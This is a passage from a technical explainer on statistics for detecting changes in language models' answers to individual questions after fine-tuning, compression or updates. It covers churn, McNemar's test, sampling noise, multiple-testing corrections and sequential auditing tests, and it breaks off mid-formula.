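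Such tests need a lot of data. Suppose AUROC is 0.75 both before and after fine-tuning, and half the answers are right. If the two versions answer separate sets of 100 questions, the 90% interval for the difference extends about 0.11 on each side, so even a loss of 0.1 could go unnoticed. With 1,000 questions each, it extends about 0.04. Each version would need more than 3,000 questions for the interval to fit within the 0.02 margin that Dong and colleagues used. Giving both versions the same questions usually reduces the number needed, because some of the chance variation cancels.

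The base and tuned models must also be given identical prompts. On the textbook summaries, the final version of Gemma 3 12B had a $d'$ of 0.68 with the plain prompt but 0.27 with its chat template. Comparing the base model under one format with the tuned model under the other would mix the effect of training with that of the format. One shared prompt may not be enough. Laubrock tried three, and the average decline was similar with each, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decline with all three.

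The answers or scores must also vary, because discrimination can't be measured from constant ones. Kumaran excluded one model's numerical ratings on one benchmark because more than 98% of them were 100. In such cases, researchers need a graded measure, such as the log-odds of the two answers.

Correctness discrimination also depends on which questions the model gets wrong. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 90% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 50 with 60% confidence, of which 30 are right. Its AUROC is 0.70. Fine-tuning then teaches it the answers to 15 of the 20 questions it got wrong at 60% confidence, without changing any of its confidence scores. Now 45 answers in each group are right, and AUROC is 0.50. The scores no longer separate right answers from wrong ones because fine-tuning corrected most of the lower-confidence mistakes.

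AUROC can shift in this way even if accuracy is constant, because a model can gain some right answers and lose as many others. Accuracy was stable in Steyvers and colleagues' study, which makes this explanation for their gains less likely but doesn't rule it out. Researchers can check by recomputing AUROC on only the questions to which both versions gave the same answer. Both versions are then right on the same questions, so any change in AUROC must come from the confidence scores. These questions may be easier than the rest, so researchers should also report the AUROC for all questions.

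## How can accuracy stay the same while answers to individual questions change?

Fine-tuning can correct some of a model's wrong answers and make some of its right answers wrong. The change in accuracy depends only on the difference between these two counts, so accuracy can stay the same even when many answers change.

### Gains, losses and churn

Suppose two versions of a model answer the same $N$ questions. Let $g$ be the number of gains, which only the new version gets right, and $l$ the number of losses, which only the old version gets right. Then

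$$\text{change in accuracy} = \frac{g-l}{N}, \qquad \text{churn} = \frac{g+l}{N}$$

*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) compares two hypothetical prompt revisions that each add two right answers. One corrects two answers and breaks none, while the other corrects ten and breaks eight. The paper's experiments changed prompts rather than weights, but the same arithmetic applies to fine-tuning. On 393 MMLU questions, rewritten prompts corrected 31 of GPT-4o-mini's answers and broke 23. Accuracy rose by 2 points, but 14% of the questions switched between right and wrong.

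Accuracy limits how large churn can be. If both versions are right on 60% of the questions, churn can be from zero to 80%. If both are right on 95%, it can't exceed 10%. Churn leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another, so it understates how many answers changed.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, asks whether gains and losses differ by more than chance would explain. It ignores the questions that both versions get right or both get wrong, because these don't favour either version. If neither version is more accurate overall, each flip is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, like a coin toss. The exact form of the test gives the probability $p$ of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. With many flips, one can instead compute

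$$\chi^2 = \frac{(g-l)^2}{g+l}$$

and treat a value above 3.84 as significant at the 5% level.

With 34 flips, a split of 24 to 10 gives $p = 0.02$, and a split of 19 to 15 gives $p = 0.61$. An even split gives $p = 1$, as it should, because equal gains and losses are no evidence of a net change. But $p$ would also be 1 for an even split of 3,400 flips, so the test can't show whether two versions give similar answers.

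Nor does a high $p$ prove that the two versions are equally accurate, as Singh (2026) stresses in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*. That takes an equivalence test with a margin $m$ set in advance. If the true difference is zero, the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of passing is about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{m}\right)^2 \times \text{churn}$$

A margin of 2 points requires about 770 questions if churn is 5% and about 2,630 if it is 17%. Churn therefore matters even to a developer who cares only about average accuracy, because more flips make the change in accuracy harder to measure.

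### Flips from a moved threshold

Changing a model's threshold can flip many of its answers without changing how well it tells the two kinds of question apart. The table shows this for 100 questions of each kind, using the earlier example of a model with a $d'$ of 1. When the threshold falls, hits rise from 69% to 84% and false alarms from 31% to 50%.

| Right answer | Right both times | Gained | Lost | Wrong both times |
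|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 69 | 15 | 0 | 16 |
| No | 50 | 0 | 19 | 31 |
| Total | 119 | 15 | 19 | 47 |

Accuracy falls by only 2 points, but 17% of the answers flip. An answer flips only when the evidence for it lies between the old threshold and the new one.

A shift in the criterion $c$ need not lower accuracy. If $c$ moves from 0.25 to −0.25, hits rise from 60% to 77% and false alarms from 23% to 40%. Accuracy stays at 69% because the two values of $c$ are equally far from the midpoint, but 17% of the answers flip.

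Flips of this kind are easy to recognise because they all go from "no" to "yes". The model therefore gains accuracy only on questions whose correct answer is "yes" and loses it only on questions whose correct answer is "no". If fine-tuning had changed the information stored in the model, we would expect both gains and losses on each kind of question.

In Dong and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3 8B, both answers changed from "No" to "Yes" in 59 pairs of nearly identical problems. In each pair, one answer became correct and the other became wrong, so all 118 answers changed while accuracy on them stayed at 50%.

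### Flips from training randomness

Two training runs on the same data can also produce models that are equally accurate but make different mistakes. A random seed determines the random parts of a run, such as the order of the examples. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older and fairly small language model, with five different seeds on each of 13 tasks. The table shows four tasks with two possible answers. When two versions disagree on a question in these tasks, one is right and the other is wrong, so their disagreement rate equals the churn.

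| Task | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between seeds | Average churn between two seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 92% | 0.07 points | 4.0% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 95% | 0.16 points | 3.2% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 85% | 0.24 points | 5.2% |
| WiC (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | 68% | 2.83 points | 20.9% |

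On QQP, accuracy hardly varied between seeds, yet two versions of the model disagreed on one question in 25. Versions disagreed much more often on a few other tasks, but accuracy on those tasks also varied by 12 to 18 points between seeds, so some of the disagreements probably come from runs that learned the task badly.

At least one of the published figures must be wrong. On a task called MRPC, the reported average accuracy was 90%, but two versions of the model were reported to both be right on only 52% of the questions. If each version is wrong on 10% of the questions, both must be right on at least 80%. The study also covers only one model.

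In *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*, Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2024) studied the same effect in models that classify rows of a table, such as a loan applicant's details. They turned each row into sentences and fine-tuned T0, an open model, on up to 512 labelled examples. They repeated this with 40 seeds and used a 2-point margin to define similar accuracy. They call the conflicts between the resulting models *fine-tuning multiplicity*.

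On a German credit dataset, average accuracy was 72%, but for 23% of the applicants, at least two of the 40 versions disagreed. Any two versions disagreed on 7% of the applicants on average. On a heart disease dataset with an average accuracy of 82%, the two figures were 18% and 5%. The larger figure tends to grow as more versions are compared, so the smaller one is a better estimate of the share of answers that change when a bank or hospital replaces one version with another.

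Some of the other results contradict each other. On a dataset about income, only 11% of the inputs produced any disagreement among the 40 versions, yet two versions disagreed on 7% of the inputs on average. That average should be below 6%, because when 40 versions split between two answers, at most 51% of the pairs can disagree.

High confidence doesn't guarantee that a prediction will survive a change of seed. Hamman and colleagues therefore propose a measure of stability that needs only one fine-tuned model. They make $k$ slightly altered copies $x_i$ of the input $x$ in the model's internal representation and record the model's confidence $f$ in the same prediction each time:

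$$S(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f(x_i) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl|f(x)-f(x_i)\bigr|$$

Suppose confidence is 0.9 for the original input. If it is 0.9 for every copy too, stability is 0.9. If it is 0.9 for half the copies and 0.5 for the rest, stability is $0.7 - 0.2 = 0.5$.

On the heart disease data with 128 training examples, the measure's rank correlation with disagreement between model versions was 0.90 in absolute value, compared with 0.46 for ordinary confidence. On the German credit data, the measure did no better than confidence (0.54 against 0.57).

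### Forgetting alongside learning

Using a different seed changes, more or less at random, which questions a model gets wrong. Training on new material can also systematically improve some answers and worsen others. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* by counting gains and losses on 12 public benchmarks for almost 30 combinations of model and training method. They argue that averages are a poor measure of knowledge, because learning the name of one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another.

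Some of the flips on multiple-choice questions are just lucky guesses. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or picks one of the $k$ options at random. Wrong guesses are then $k-1$ times as common as right ones, so a model with accuracy $a$ gets a share of $(1-a)/(k-1)$ right by luck. The share of questions that a model gets right by luck before training and wrong afterwards is

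$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}})$$

They subtract this from the losses. The formula for lucky gains gives the same number, so the correction lowers churn but normally leaves the change in accuracy as it was. If accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on questions with four options, the correction is $0.067 \times 0.3$, or 2 points. (The paper says that it would reduce a loss of 10% to about 6%, but the formula gives 8%.)

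The table shows some of the corrected results as percentages of all questions.

| Model before training | Model after training | Lost | Gained | Gained minus lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Coder (further pretraining on code) | 7.6 | 6.2 | −1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Instruct | 8.0 | 8.9 | +0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruct | 10.8 | 11.4 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | s1.1 (a small set of reasoning examples) | 7.7 | 9.1 | +1.4 |
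| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | OpenThinker (a larger set) | 12.6 | 7.7 | −4.9 |

Instruction tuning changed the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by less than one percentage point, but the answers to about 22% of the questions changed, even after the correction.

However, the correction may be too small because it treats a lucky guess before training and a mistake afterwards as independent. The questions a model can't answer before training are often the ones it still can't answer afterwards. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, so its accuracy is 70%. If it learns nothing from training and guesses those same questions again, $0.4 \times 0.25 \times 0.75$, or 7.5%, of all the questions will look like losses, and the formula removes only 3 of those 7.5 percentage points.

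A model that keeps choosing the same wrong option produces fewer flips than one that guesses anew each time. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that reinforcement learning seems to have barely changed, lost only 1.3% and gained only 1.4%, so the noise that remains after the correction can be small, at least in a large and accurate model. The models answered at a temperature of 0.6, so sampling alone accounts for some of the flips.

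A loss can occur because the scoring program misses the model's answer, rather than because the model has forgotten something. When Harmon and colleagues tested coding models with a chat template, the models sometimes responded to a general question with code that contained the answer. Other models wrote a number from the list of options when the test required a letter. Singh changed only the rule for extracting answers from one model's responses to grade-school mathematics problems, and the model's measured accuracy rose from 23% to 57%.

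Gains can be misleading in the same way. Harmon and colleagues believe many of them come from models getting better at following instructions and using what they had already learned.

### Opposite changes in different subjects

Overall accuracy can also stay nearly the same when a model gets better at one subject and worse at another. Instruction tuning changed 15.2% of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's answers in a category called "Culture" from right to wrong and 3.0% from wrong to right. In mathematics, it changed 4.5% from right to wrong and 15.9% from wrong to right. On a test with 100 questions of each kind, these rates would lower accuracy by 0.4 points, although 19% of the answers would change between right and wrong. A person who uses the model only for cultural questions would see accuracy fall by 12 points.

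Llama 3.1 8B changed in the same way. It lost 25.3% and gained 3.9% in Culture, and lost 7.3% and gained 19.3% in mathematics. The Culture category consists of only two tasks, one about sports and one about film recommendations.

Reporting accuracy for each subject would reveal these changes, but gains and losses can also cancel within a subject. After further training on code turned Qwen2.5 7B into a coding model, its answers changed from right to wrong on 9.5% of the logic questions and from wrong to right on 9.7%. On the culture questions, these figures were 10.9% and 10.0%.

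### A parallel from compressed models

Singh used a much larger set of comparisons to measure how often flips in individual answers don't show up in accuracy. His audit covers compression, not fine-tuning. Compression stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, and is meant to keep the model's behaviour the same.

The audit used public test records to compare compressed models with their originals, one benchmark task at a time. In 145 of 1,707 comparisons, the two accuracies were identical. At least one question flipped in 128 of these 145, and median churn across the 145 was 7.2%. In the most extreme case, the compressed model correctly answered 34 of 198 questions that the original had missed, and missed another 34 that the original had answered correctly, so about a third of the questions flipped and McNemar's test gave $p = 1$. Exact ties are more likely on small tests like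 this one, and the records cover only models that someone chose to test and publish.

Over all 1,707 comparisons, median churn was 12.0% and the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points. Newer compression methods disturbed the models much less, with medians of 4.8% and 0.9 points, but churn was still about five times the change in accuracy. Small disturbances to a model's weights can evidently change many of its answers, even when they aren't meant to teach it anything.

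Readers can seldom check whether individual answers changed while accuracy stayed the same. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. None of the sources released the models' answers to individual questions on the tasks used to support its claim.

### Who is harmed by a hidden loss?

Corrected answers and new errors often affect different people. If a bank retrains its credit model with a new random seed and the two versions disagree about 7% of applicants, 700 out of 10,000 people get a different decision. An applicant whom the new version wrongly rejects doesn't benefit from a correct decision about someone else. Hamman and colleagues point out that a bank may have to update its model for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as a customer using a legal right to have their data deleted. That update could change the model's decisions about other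 people.

An update that leaves a model's accuracy unchanged can still harm users who rely on answers that used to be right. Suppose a nurse checks a model's answers to 50 routine questions, finds them all correct and stops checking. After an update, the model's accuracy on thousands of other questions is the same, but three of the 50 answers are now wrong. The published accuracy gives the nurse no reason to check them again.

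Updates to commercial models have had this effect. Mitra and Mahmud cite a study of toxicity detection by Ma and colleagues (2024, not the group that developed DCPO), in which 10.9% of individual predictions got worse across updates. In 87.9% of the cases where an update improved accuracy, it also made some correct predictions wrong.

Image classifiers have the same problem. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term *negative flip* for an image that the old model classifies correctly and the new one doesn't. Its example is photo software that, after an update, mislabels pictures it used to label correctly. This feels like a step backward to the owner even if total errors have fallen. Negative flips can also disrupt other software that depends on the model's output. Two image classifiers of the same design, trained from different random starting weights,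 both reached 78.3% accuracy but differed on 10.4% of the images.

### Training that preserves right answers

One way to reduce losses is to penalise the new model for departing from the old one. Ordinary distillation does this on every training example, including those that the old model got wrong, so it also discourages gains. Yan and colleagues instead used *focal distillation*, which adds the following penalty to the usual loss:

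$$\sum_i \bigl[\alpha + \beta\,\mathbf{1}(\text{old model right on } i)\bigr]\,D_i$$

Here $D_i$ is the distance between the two models' outputs on example $i$, and $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the old model was right and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 4$, for instance, the penalty for departing from the old model is five times as large where the old model was right as where it was wrong.

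Focal distillation cut negative flips from 6.44% of images to 2.35% when the same kind of network was trained twice on the ImageNet dataset. The new model's error rate was 30.5%, compared with 30.3% without focal distillation. Giving more weight to the images that the old model had classified correctly reduced negative flips only to 5.72%, and it made them more common on a second dataset.

But if losses fall and accuracy stays the same, gains must fall too. In the ImageNet experiment, they fell from about 6.4% to 2.1%, so the penalty mainly made the new model more like the old one. That does little harm when the two versions are equally good, but a developer who wants the new model to learn something also has to check that the penalty doesn't prevent this.

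*MUSCLE* (2024) applies a similar idea to language models when a developer has fine-tuned a model for a task and wants to move to a newer base model. The developer trains a small add-on for the new base model, using the old fine-tuned model as a guide to the tokens or answers that the old model predicted correctly. The goal is to get the newer model's higher accuracy with fewer negative flips.

Another approach is to average a model's weights from before and after training, which requires no further training. Harmon and colleagues found that this didn't reliably reduce losses. In one case, the averaged model repeated words and phrases, often without giving an answer.

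## How are real reversals told apart from sampling noise?

Churn figures usually come from one recorded answer per question. But a model that gets a question right half the time can be right on one run and wrong on the next with no change to its weights. Researchers need repeated samples from the model before and after fine-tuning to separate this noise from the effects of fine-tuning.

### Flips between identical models

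If a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, two samples from it can differ in two ways. The first can be right and the second wrong, or the reverse, and each has a probability of $p(1-p)$. So

$$P(\text{flip}) = 2p(1-p)$$

The chance that two runs of the same model disagree on whether a question is answered correctly is zero if the model is always right or always wrong, and 50% if its probability of being right, $p$, is 0.5. Suppose 200 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions have $p = 0.5$ and the model's results on the other 800 never vary. About 100 questions will then flip between two runs, a churn of 10% with no change to the model. McNemar's test can't show that these flips are noise, because it only compares the number of gains with the number of losses, and these roughly balance.

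*Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) measured how often answers flip from sampling noise alone by running a set of models twice on the same questions. Of 4,116 pairs of answers, 221 (5.4%) flipped. The rate ranged from zero for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 10.9% for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that a model's success rates $p$ on a benchmark's questions often follow a Beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $1-a$, where $a$ is the model's average accuracy. This gives a rough estimate of spurious churn, the share of questions that flip between right and wrong across two runs of the same model because of sampling noise. Each question flips with probability $2p(1-p)$. Because the distribution's variance is $a(1-a)/2$, this probability averages $a(1-a)$ across questions. A model with 90% accuracy would flip on 9% of questions, and one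 with 70% accuracy on 21%. Harmon and colleagues' figure of about 22% for the instruction tuning of Llama 3.1 8B includes some of this noise, so it is unclear how many of those flips were real.

Language models used as graders also add noise. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had a fixed version of a model compare the same pairs of responses ten times at temperature zero. Two runs disagreed on 4.9% of the comparisons in one benchmark and 5.3% in another.

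### Testing one question

The remedy is to draw $K$ samples from each version under identical settings and compare the two success rates. The standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_{\text{old}}(1-p_{\text{old}})+p_{\text{new}}(1-p_{\text{new}})}{K}}$$

and $z$ is the difference divided by its standard error. For a single question, a $z$ beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level.

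| Samples per version | SE, fall from 70% to 30% | Expected $z$, 70% to 30% | Expected $z$, 60% to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.5 points | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 30 | 11.8 points | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 6.5 points | 6.2 | 2.9 |

As with a single version, the formula is unreliable when all or none of the samples are right. If the old version gets ten out of ten right and the new one gets six out of ten, $z$ is 2.6, which looks significant. Fisher's exact test is safer. It holds the total number of right answers fixed at 16 and calculates how often a random division of the 20 answers between the versions would be at least as uneven. Here $p = 0.09$, which is not significant.

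In a reversal, the two versions' success rates on a question lie on opposite sides of 50%, so a significant difference isn't always a reversal. A fall from 95% to 60% may be far larger than noise, but the new version still gets the question right more often than not.

Using identical settings effectively means testing both versions over the same period. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* points out that if the service runs badly during one of two runs, the result looks the same as a higher flip rate. Mixing requests to both versions in random order spreads any service problems across both.

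### A thousand tests at once

A test at the 5% level wrongly flags about 10 of the 200 uncertain questions in the first example. If all 1,000 questions were uncertain, it would wrongly flag about 50. A *Bonferroni correction* keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5% by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. With 1,000 questions, each test must reach $p = 0.00005$, or a $z$ of 4.06. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest $p$-value with 0.05/1,000, the next with 0.05/999 and so on, and stops at the first $p$-value above its threshold.

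The *Benjamini–Hochberg* method limits the average share of false alarms among the reported changes to 5%. It sorts the $p$-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of tests, and reports a change for every question up to that point. If it reports changes for 100 of 1,000 questions, the cutoff is $p = 0.005$.

The table shows how many samples per version each approach needs to detect a fall from 70% to 30%. With the sample size in the third column, the expected difference just reaches the cutoff, so the test still misses half of such reversals.

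| Correction, 1,000 questions | Cutoff for $z$ | Samples for a 50% chance | Samples for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.96 | 10 | 21 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 100 changes reported | 2.81 | 21 | 35 |
| Bonferroni | 4.06 | 43 | 63 |

### Fifty samples per question

In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked each of three commercial OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) 900 questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably changed if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was significant under Fisher's test after Benjamini–Hochberg correction. These models are successive releases, so they may differ in much more than fine-tuning.

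| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in accuracy (points) | Questions improved | Questions worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA (knowledge) | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Omni-MATH (mathematics) | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | IFBench (following instructions) | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
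| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

On every benchmark, each upgrade made the model reliably better on some questions and reliably worse on others. Some of the losses were due to formatting. When Xu and Wu used a scoring rule that ignores surface formatting, the 3.9-point fall on IFBench shrank to 0.04 points. They chose benchmarks on which these models' results varied, so the shares of questions that reliably changed would be lower on most popular tests.

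Xu and Wu counted 457 reliable changes, including those in the direct upgrade from GPT-5.4 to Sol. They then picked one of the 50 answers at random for each question and model, to imitate an ordinary benchmark run. This produced 396 flips, but only 207 matched a reliable change in the same direction. The single answers showed no flip for 232 of the 457 reliable changes and a flip in the wrong direction for 18.

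Xu and Wu checked their results by shuffling the version labels within each question 1,000 times and repeating the analysis. At least 95% of the shuffles produced no reliable changes, and they conclude that every change they reported lies above the noise. However, the Benjamini–Hochberg method guarantees this shuffling result when no question has changed. When some have, it still allows an average of up to 5% of reported changes to be false alarms, or about 23 of the 457. Shuffling also can't rule out a change in the service between phases, because Xu and Wu queried the models one after another over two weeks.

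In *Beyond the Mean* (2026), Cacioli drew ten samples per question from small open models. He found reliable changes on 21% of questions between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and on 28% between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. According to Xu and Wu's summary of the study, single samples missed 42% of the changed questions and wrongly flagged 25% of the unchanged ones.

### Regression to the mean

Developers often check how the new version does on the questions that the old version got right, which makes the new version look worse than it is. If the model always gets 600 of the 800 predictable questions right, and in one run also gets about 100 of the 200 uncertain ones right, it scores 700 out of 1,000. An identical model would get only about 650 of those 700 right, or 93%, because the luck that helped in the first run doesn't carry over. It would also get about 50 of the other 300 right, so its total would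 again be about 700.

This is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of results selected for being extreme to be less extreme when measured again. To correct for it, researchers select questions using one batch of samples, then compare the versions using only a second, fresh batch. In the example, a second run of the old version would also get about 650 of the 700 right, so the apparent loss disappears.

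*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) applies the same idea to leaderboards, where the top model's score tends to be too high because luck helped it rank first. It ranks the models on half of the tasks and scores the top-ranked model on the other half. To confirm a reversal on a single question, the researcher has to split that question's samples instead, since results on other questions can't confirm it.

Counting only statistically reliable changes also exaggerates the typical size of a change. The median reliable change in Cacioli's Llama comparison was 50 percentage points. But with ten samples per version, a difference near the middle of the scale must be about 40 points to reach a $z$ of 1.96, so smaller changes had little chance of being included in that median.

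A *hierarchical model* corrects for selection without a second batch. It treats the success rates of all the questions as draws from one distribution and moves each estimate towards the average, by more when there are fewer samples. With Wang's Beta distribution, a model that gets $x$ out of $K$ samples right has an estimated success rate of

$$\hat{p} = \frac{x+a}{K+1}$$

One correction for sampling noise amounts to adding an imaginary sample with the average score to each question's results. If average accuracy is 70%, a question that the model got right in its only sample has an estimated success rate of 85%, so an unchanged model would miss about 15% of such questions on the next run. If the model got a question right in all ten samples, the estimate is 97%. The correction's accuracy depends on the assumed distribution of success rates across questions. Drawing a second batch of samples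 avoids that assumption.

A second batch can also save samples, because only the selected questions need it. Suppose a researcher draws 20 samples per version on each of 1,000 questions, and the versions differ by at least 20 points on 100 of them. Drawing another 50 samples on those 100 questions brings the total to 25,000 per version. With a Bonferroni correction for 100 tests, the researcher would detect about three quarters of the falls from 70% to 30%. Drawing 63 samples on every question would raise that to 80% but require 63,000 samples per version.

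### Do the same questions change again?

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, used several of these safeguards to study flips caused by irrelevant text. Their main experiment left the model's weights unchanged and placed about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words before benchmark questions. For each question, they drew 20 samples without this text and 20 with it (two for each of ten different texts), all at temperature 1.

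Average accuracy hardly changed in most models. To measure the harm on individual questions, Zhang and colleagues averaged the falls in accuracy on the tenth of questions where it fell most. Some questions land in that tenth by chance, so they estimated how large the average fall would be from noise alone and subtracted it. For this estimate, they simulated experiments in which both conditions used resampled answers from the prompts without added text. They also tried a split-sample estimate, which picks the worst tenth using half of the samples and measures the fall using the other half. The table gives their results in percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

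| Model | Change in accuracy | Fall in worst tenth, as observed | Expected from noise alone | After subtracting noise | Split-sample estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 20.6 | 10.6 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 36.8 | 10.6 | 26.2 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 30.7 | 11.0 | 19.7 | 23.5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 56.5 | 9.2 | 47.3 | 51.8 |

Subtracting the noise removes about half of GPT-5.5's apparent fall, which is probably too much. Luck alone decides which questions are in the worst tenth only when no question has really changed. Questions with large real falls take up some of those places, which leaves fewer for questions that were only unlucky. The split-sample estimate of the real fall was higher than the subtraction estimate in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, but it may still be too low because half of the samples can't identify the true worst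 tenth exactly.

Zhang and colleagues then checked whether the changes were repeatable by measuring *split-half reliability*. They calculated each question's change separately from each half of the samples and correlated the two results across questions. If every change were noise, the correlation would be about zero. It averaged 0.73 on MMLU-Pro and between 0.50 and 0.62 on the other three benchmarks.

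Each half has only half the data, so the full set of samples is more reliable than this correlation suggests. The Spearman–Brown formula adjusts for the difference:

$$\rho = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

A correlation of 0.73 corresponds to a reliability, $\rho$, of 0.84, which means that real differences between questions account for about 84% of the variance in the measured changes. Reliability can also be used for a simple hierarchical correction. If the average change is near zero, the best linear estimate of a question's true change is $\rho$ times the measured one, so a measured fall of 40 points becomes 34. For GPT-5.5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark, the correlation was only 0.35, so the same fall would become 21 points. This rule shrinks every change by the same proportion, which is too much for the few large real changes and too little for the many small accidental ones.

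Repeatable changes can differ from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the changes had an average correlation of 0.00 between models. Noise can't explain this, because at these reliabilities it would weaken a true correlation by a quarter at most. A developer therefore can't use the questions that changed in one model to predict which will change in another.

A smaller part of the study examined fine-tuning, measuring the probability of the correct option instead of sampling answers. Irrelevant text changed that probability by an average of 3.7 points in the base version of Qwen3.5 9B and 6.3 points in the post-trained version. For Gemma 4 12B, the figures were 6.7 and 8.4. In OLMo 3 7B, SFT and then DPO each increased the effect. Stray text in the prompt can therefore itself produce differences when a developer compares a base model with its tuned version.

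### More questions or more samples?

Average accuracy calls for a different design from single questions. The standard analysis comes from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool. Measured success rates then vary because some questions are harder than others and because each rate comes from only $K$ samples. These two variances add, and averaging over $N$ independent questions divides their sum by $N$:

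$$\text{Var}(\text{mean accuracy}) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\text{Var}(p) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{K}\right)$$

More questions reduce both terms, and more samples only the second. With a budget of $B = NK$ responses, substituting $N = B/K$ gives

$$\text{Var} = \frac{K\,\text{Var}(p) + \mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{B}$$

This grows with $K$, so one sample on each of many questions is best if new questions cost nothing. In practice someone has to write and check them. If a new question costs $c$ times as much as a sample, the total cost is proportional to $N(c+K)$, and the variance for a given cost is lowest at

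$$K = \sqrt{c\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{\text{Var}(p)}}$$

In Miller's example, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so $\text{Var}(p)$ is 1/12 and the average of $p(1-p)$ is 1/6. If adding a question takes 50 times the resources of drawing a sample, the best number of samples per question, $K$, is 10.

When the same questions are used before and after fine-tuning, $\text{Var}(p)$ becomes the variance of the true *change* in success rate, and the sampling terms of the two versions add together. The same questions are hard for similar models, so this variance is often small and extra samples help more. Wang compared many pairs of models and found that sampling usually contributed more noise than the choice of questions. In one comparison of two training runs from the same starting point, the standard error from sampling was about six times that from the choice of questions.

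If the success rates of both versions are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the change is 1/12. (Miller gives 1/9, but his own figures lead to 1/12.) The table compares three ways to allocate 10,000 responses per version.

| Questions × samples | SE of the change in accuracy | Expected $z$, fall from 70% to 30% | Bonferroni cutoff for $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
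| 10,000 × 1 | 0.6 points | 0.6 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 × 10 | 1.1 points | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| 200 × 50 | 2.1 points | 4.4 | 3.7 |

The first design gives the best estimate of average accuracy but can't be used to find reversals. The last design can find large reversals, but it estimates average accuracy three times less precisely.

If the developer cares only about these questions, not a larger pool, their difficulty adds no error and only the sampling term remains. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) describes a suitable test for a gain in average accuracy. It drew 32 responses per question before and after SFT on competition mathematics, then randomly reassigned each question's results between the two versions 100,000 times to see how often chance alone produced as large a gain.

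Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove sampling noise. On a true-or-false test with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, temperature zero turns every rate into 0 or 1. This raises the variance of the success rates across questions, $\text{Var}(p)$, from 1/12 to 1/4. That equals the total variance with one sample per question at temperature 1, and drawing more samples at temperature zero can't reduce it.

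### Testing until a change appears

If a developer monitoring a model keeps sampling until an ordinary test gives a significant result, false alarms become more likely. Running a 5% test after each of five equal batches, and stopping at the first significant result, raises the false-alarm rate to about 14%.

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, adapted a *sequential test* that stays valid however often someone checks it. The test works like a series of bets that the model has changed. Both versions respond to each prompt, and a scoring program rates the responses between 0 and 1, for instance for toxicity. A small neural network $\phi$, trained only on earlier prompts, turns the old version's score $b$ and the new version's score $b'$ into a bet. The bettor's wealth starts at 1, and each prompt multiplies it by

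$$S = \frac{1+\phi(b)-\phi(b')}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

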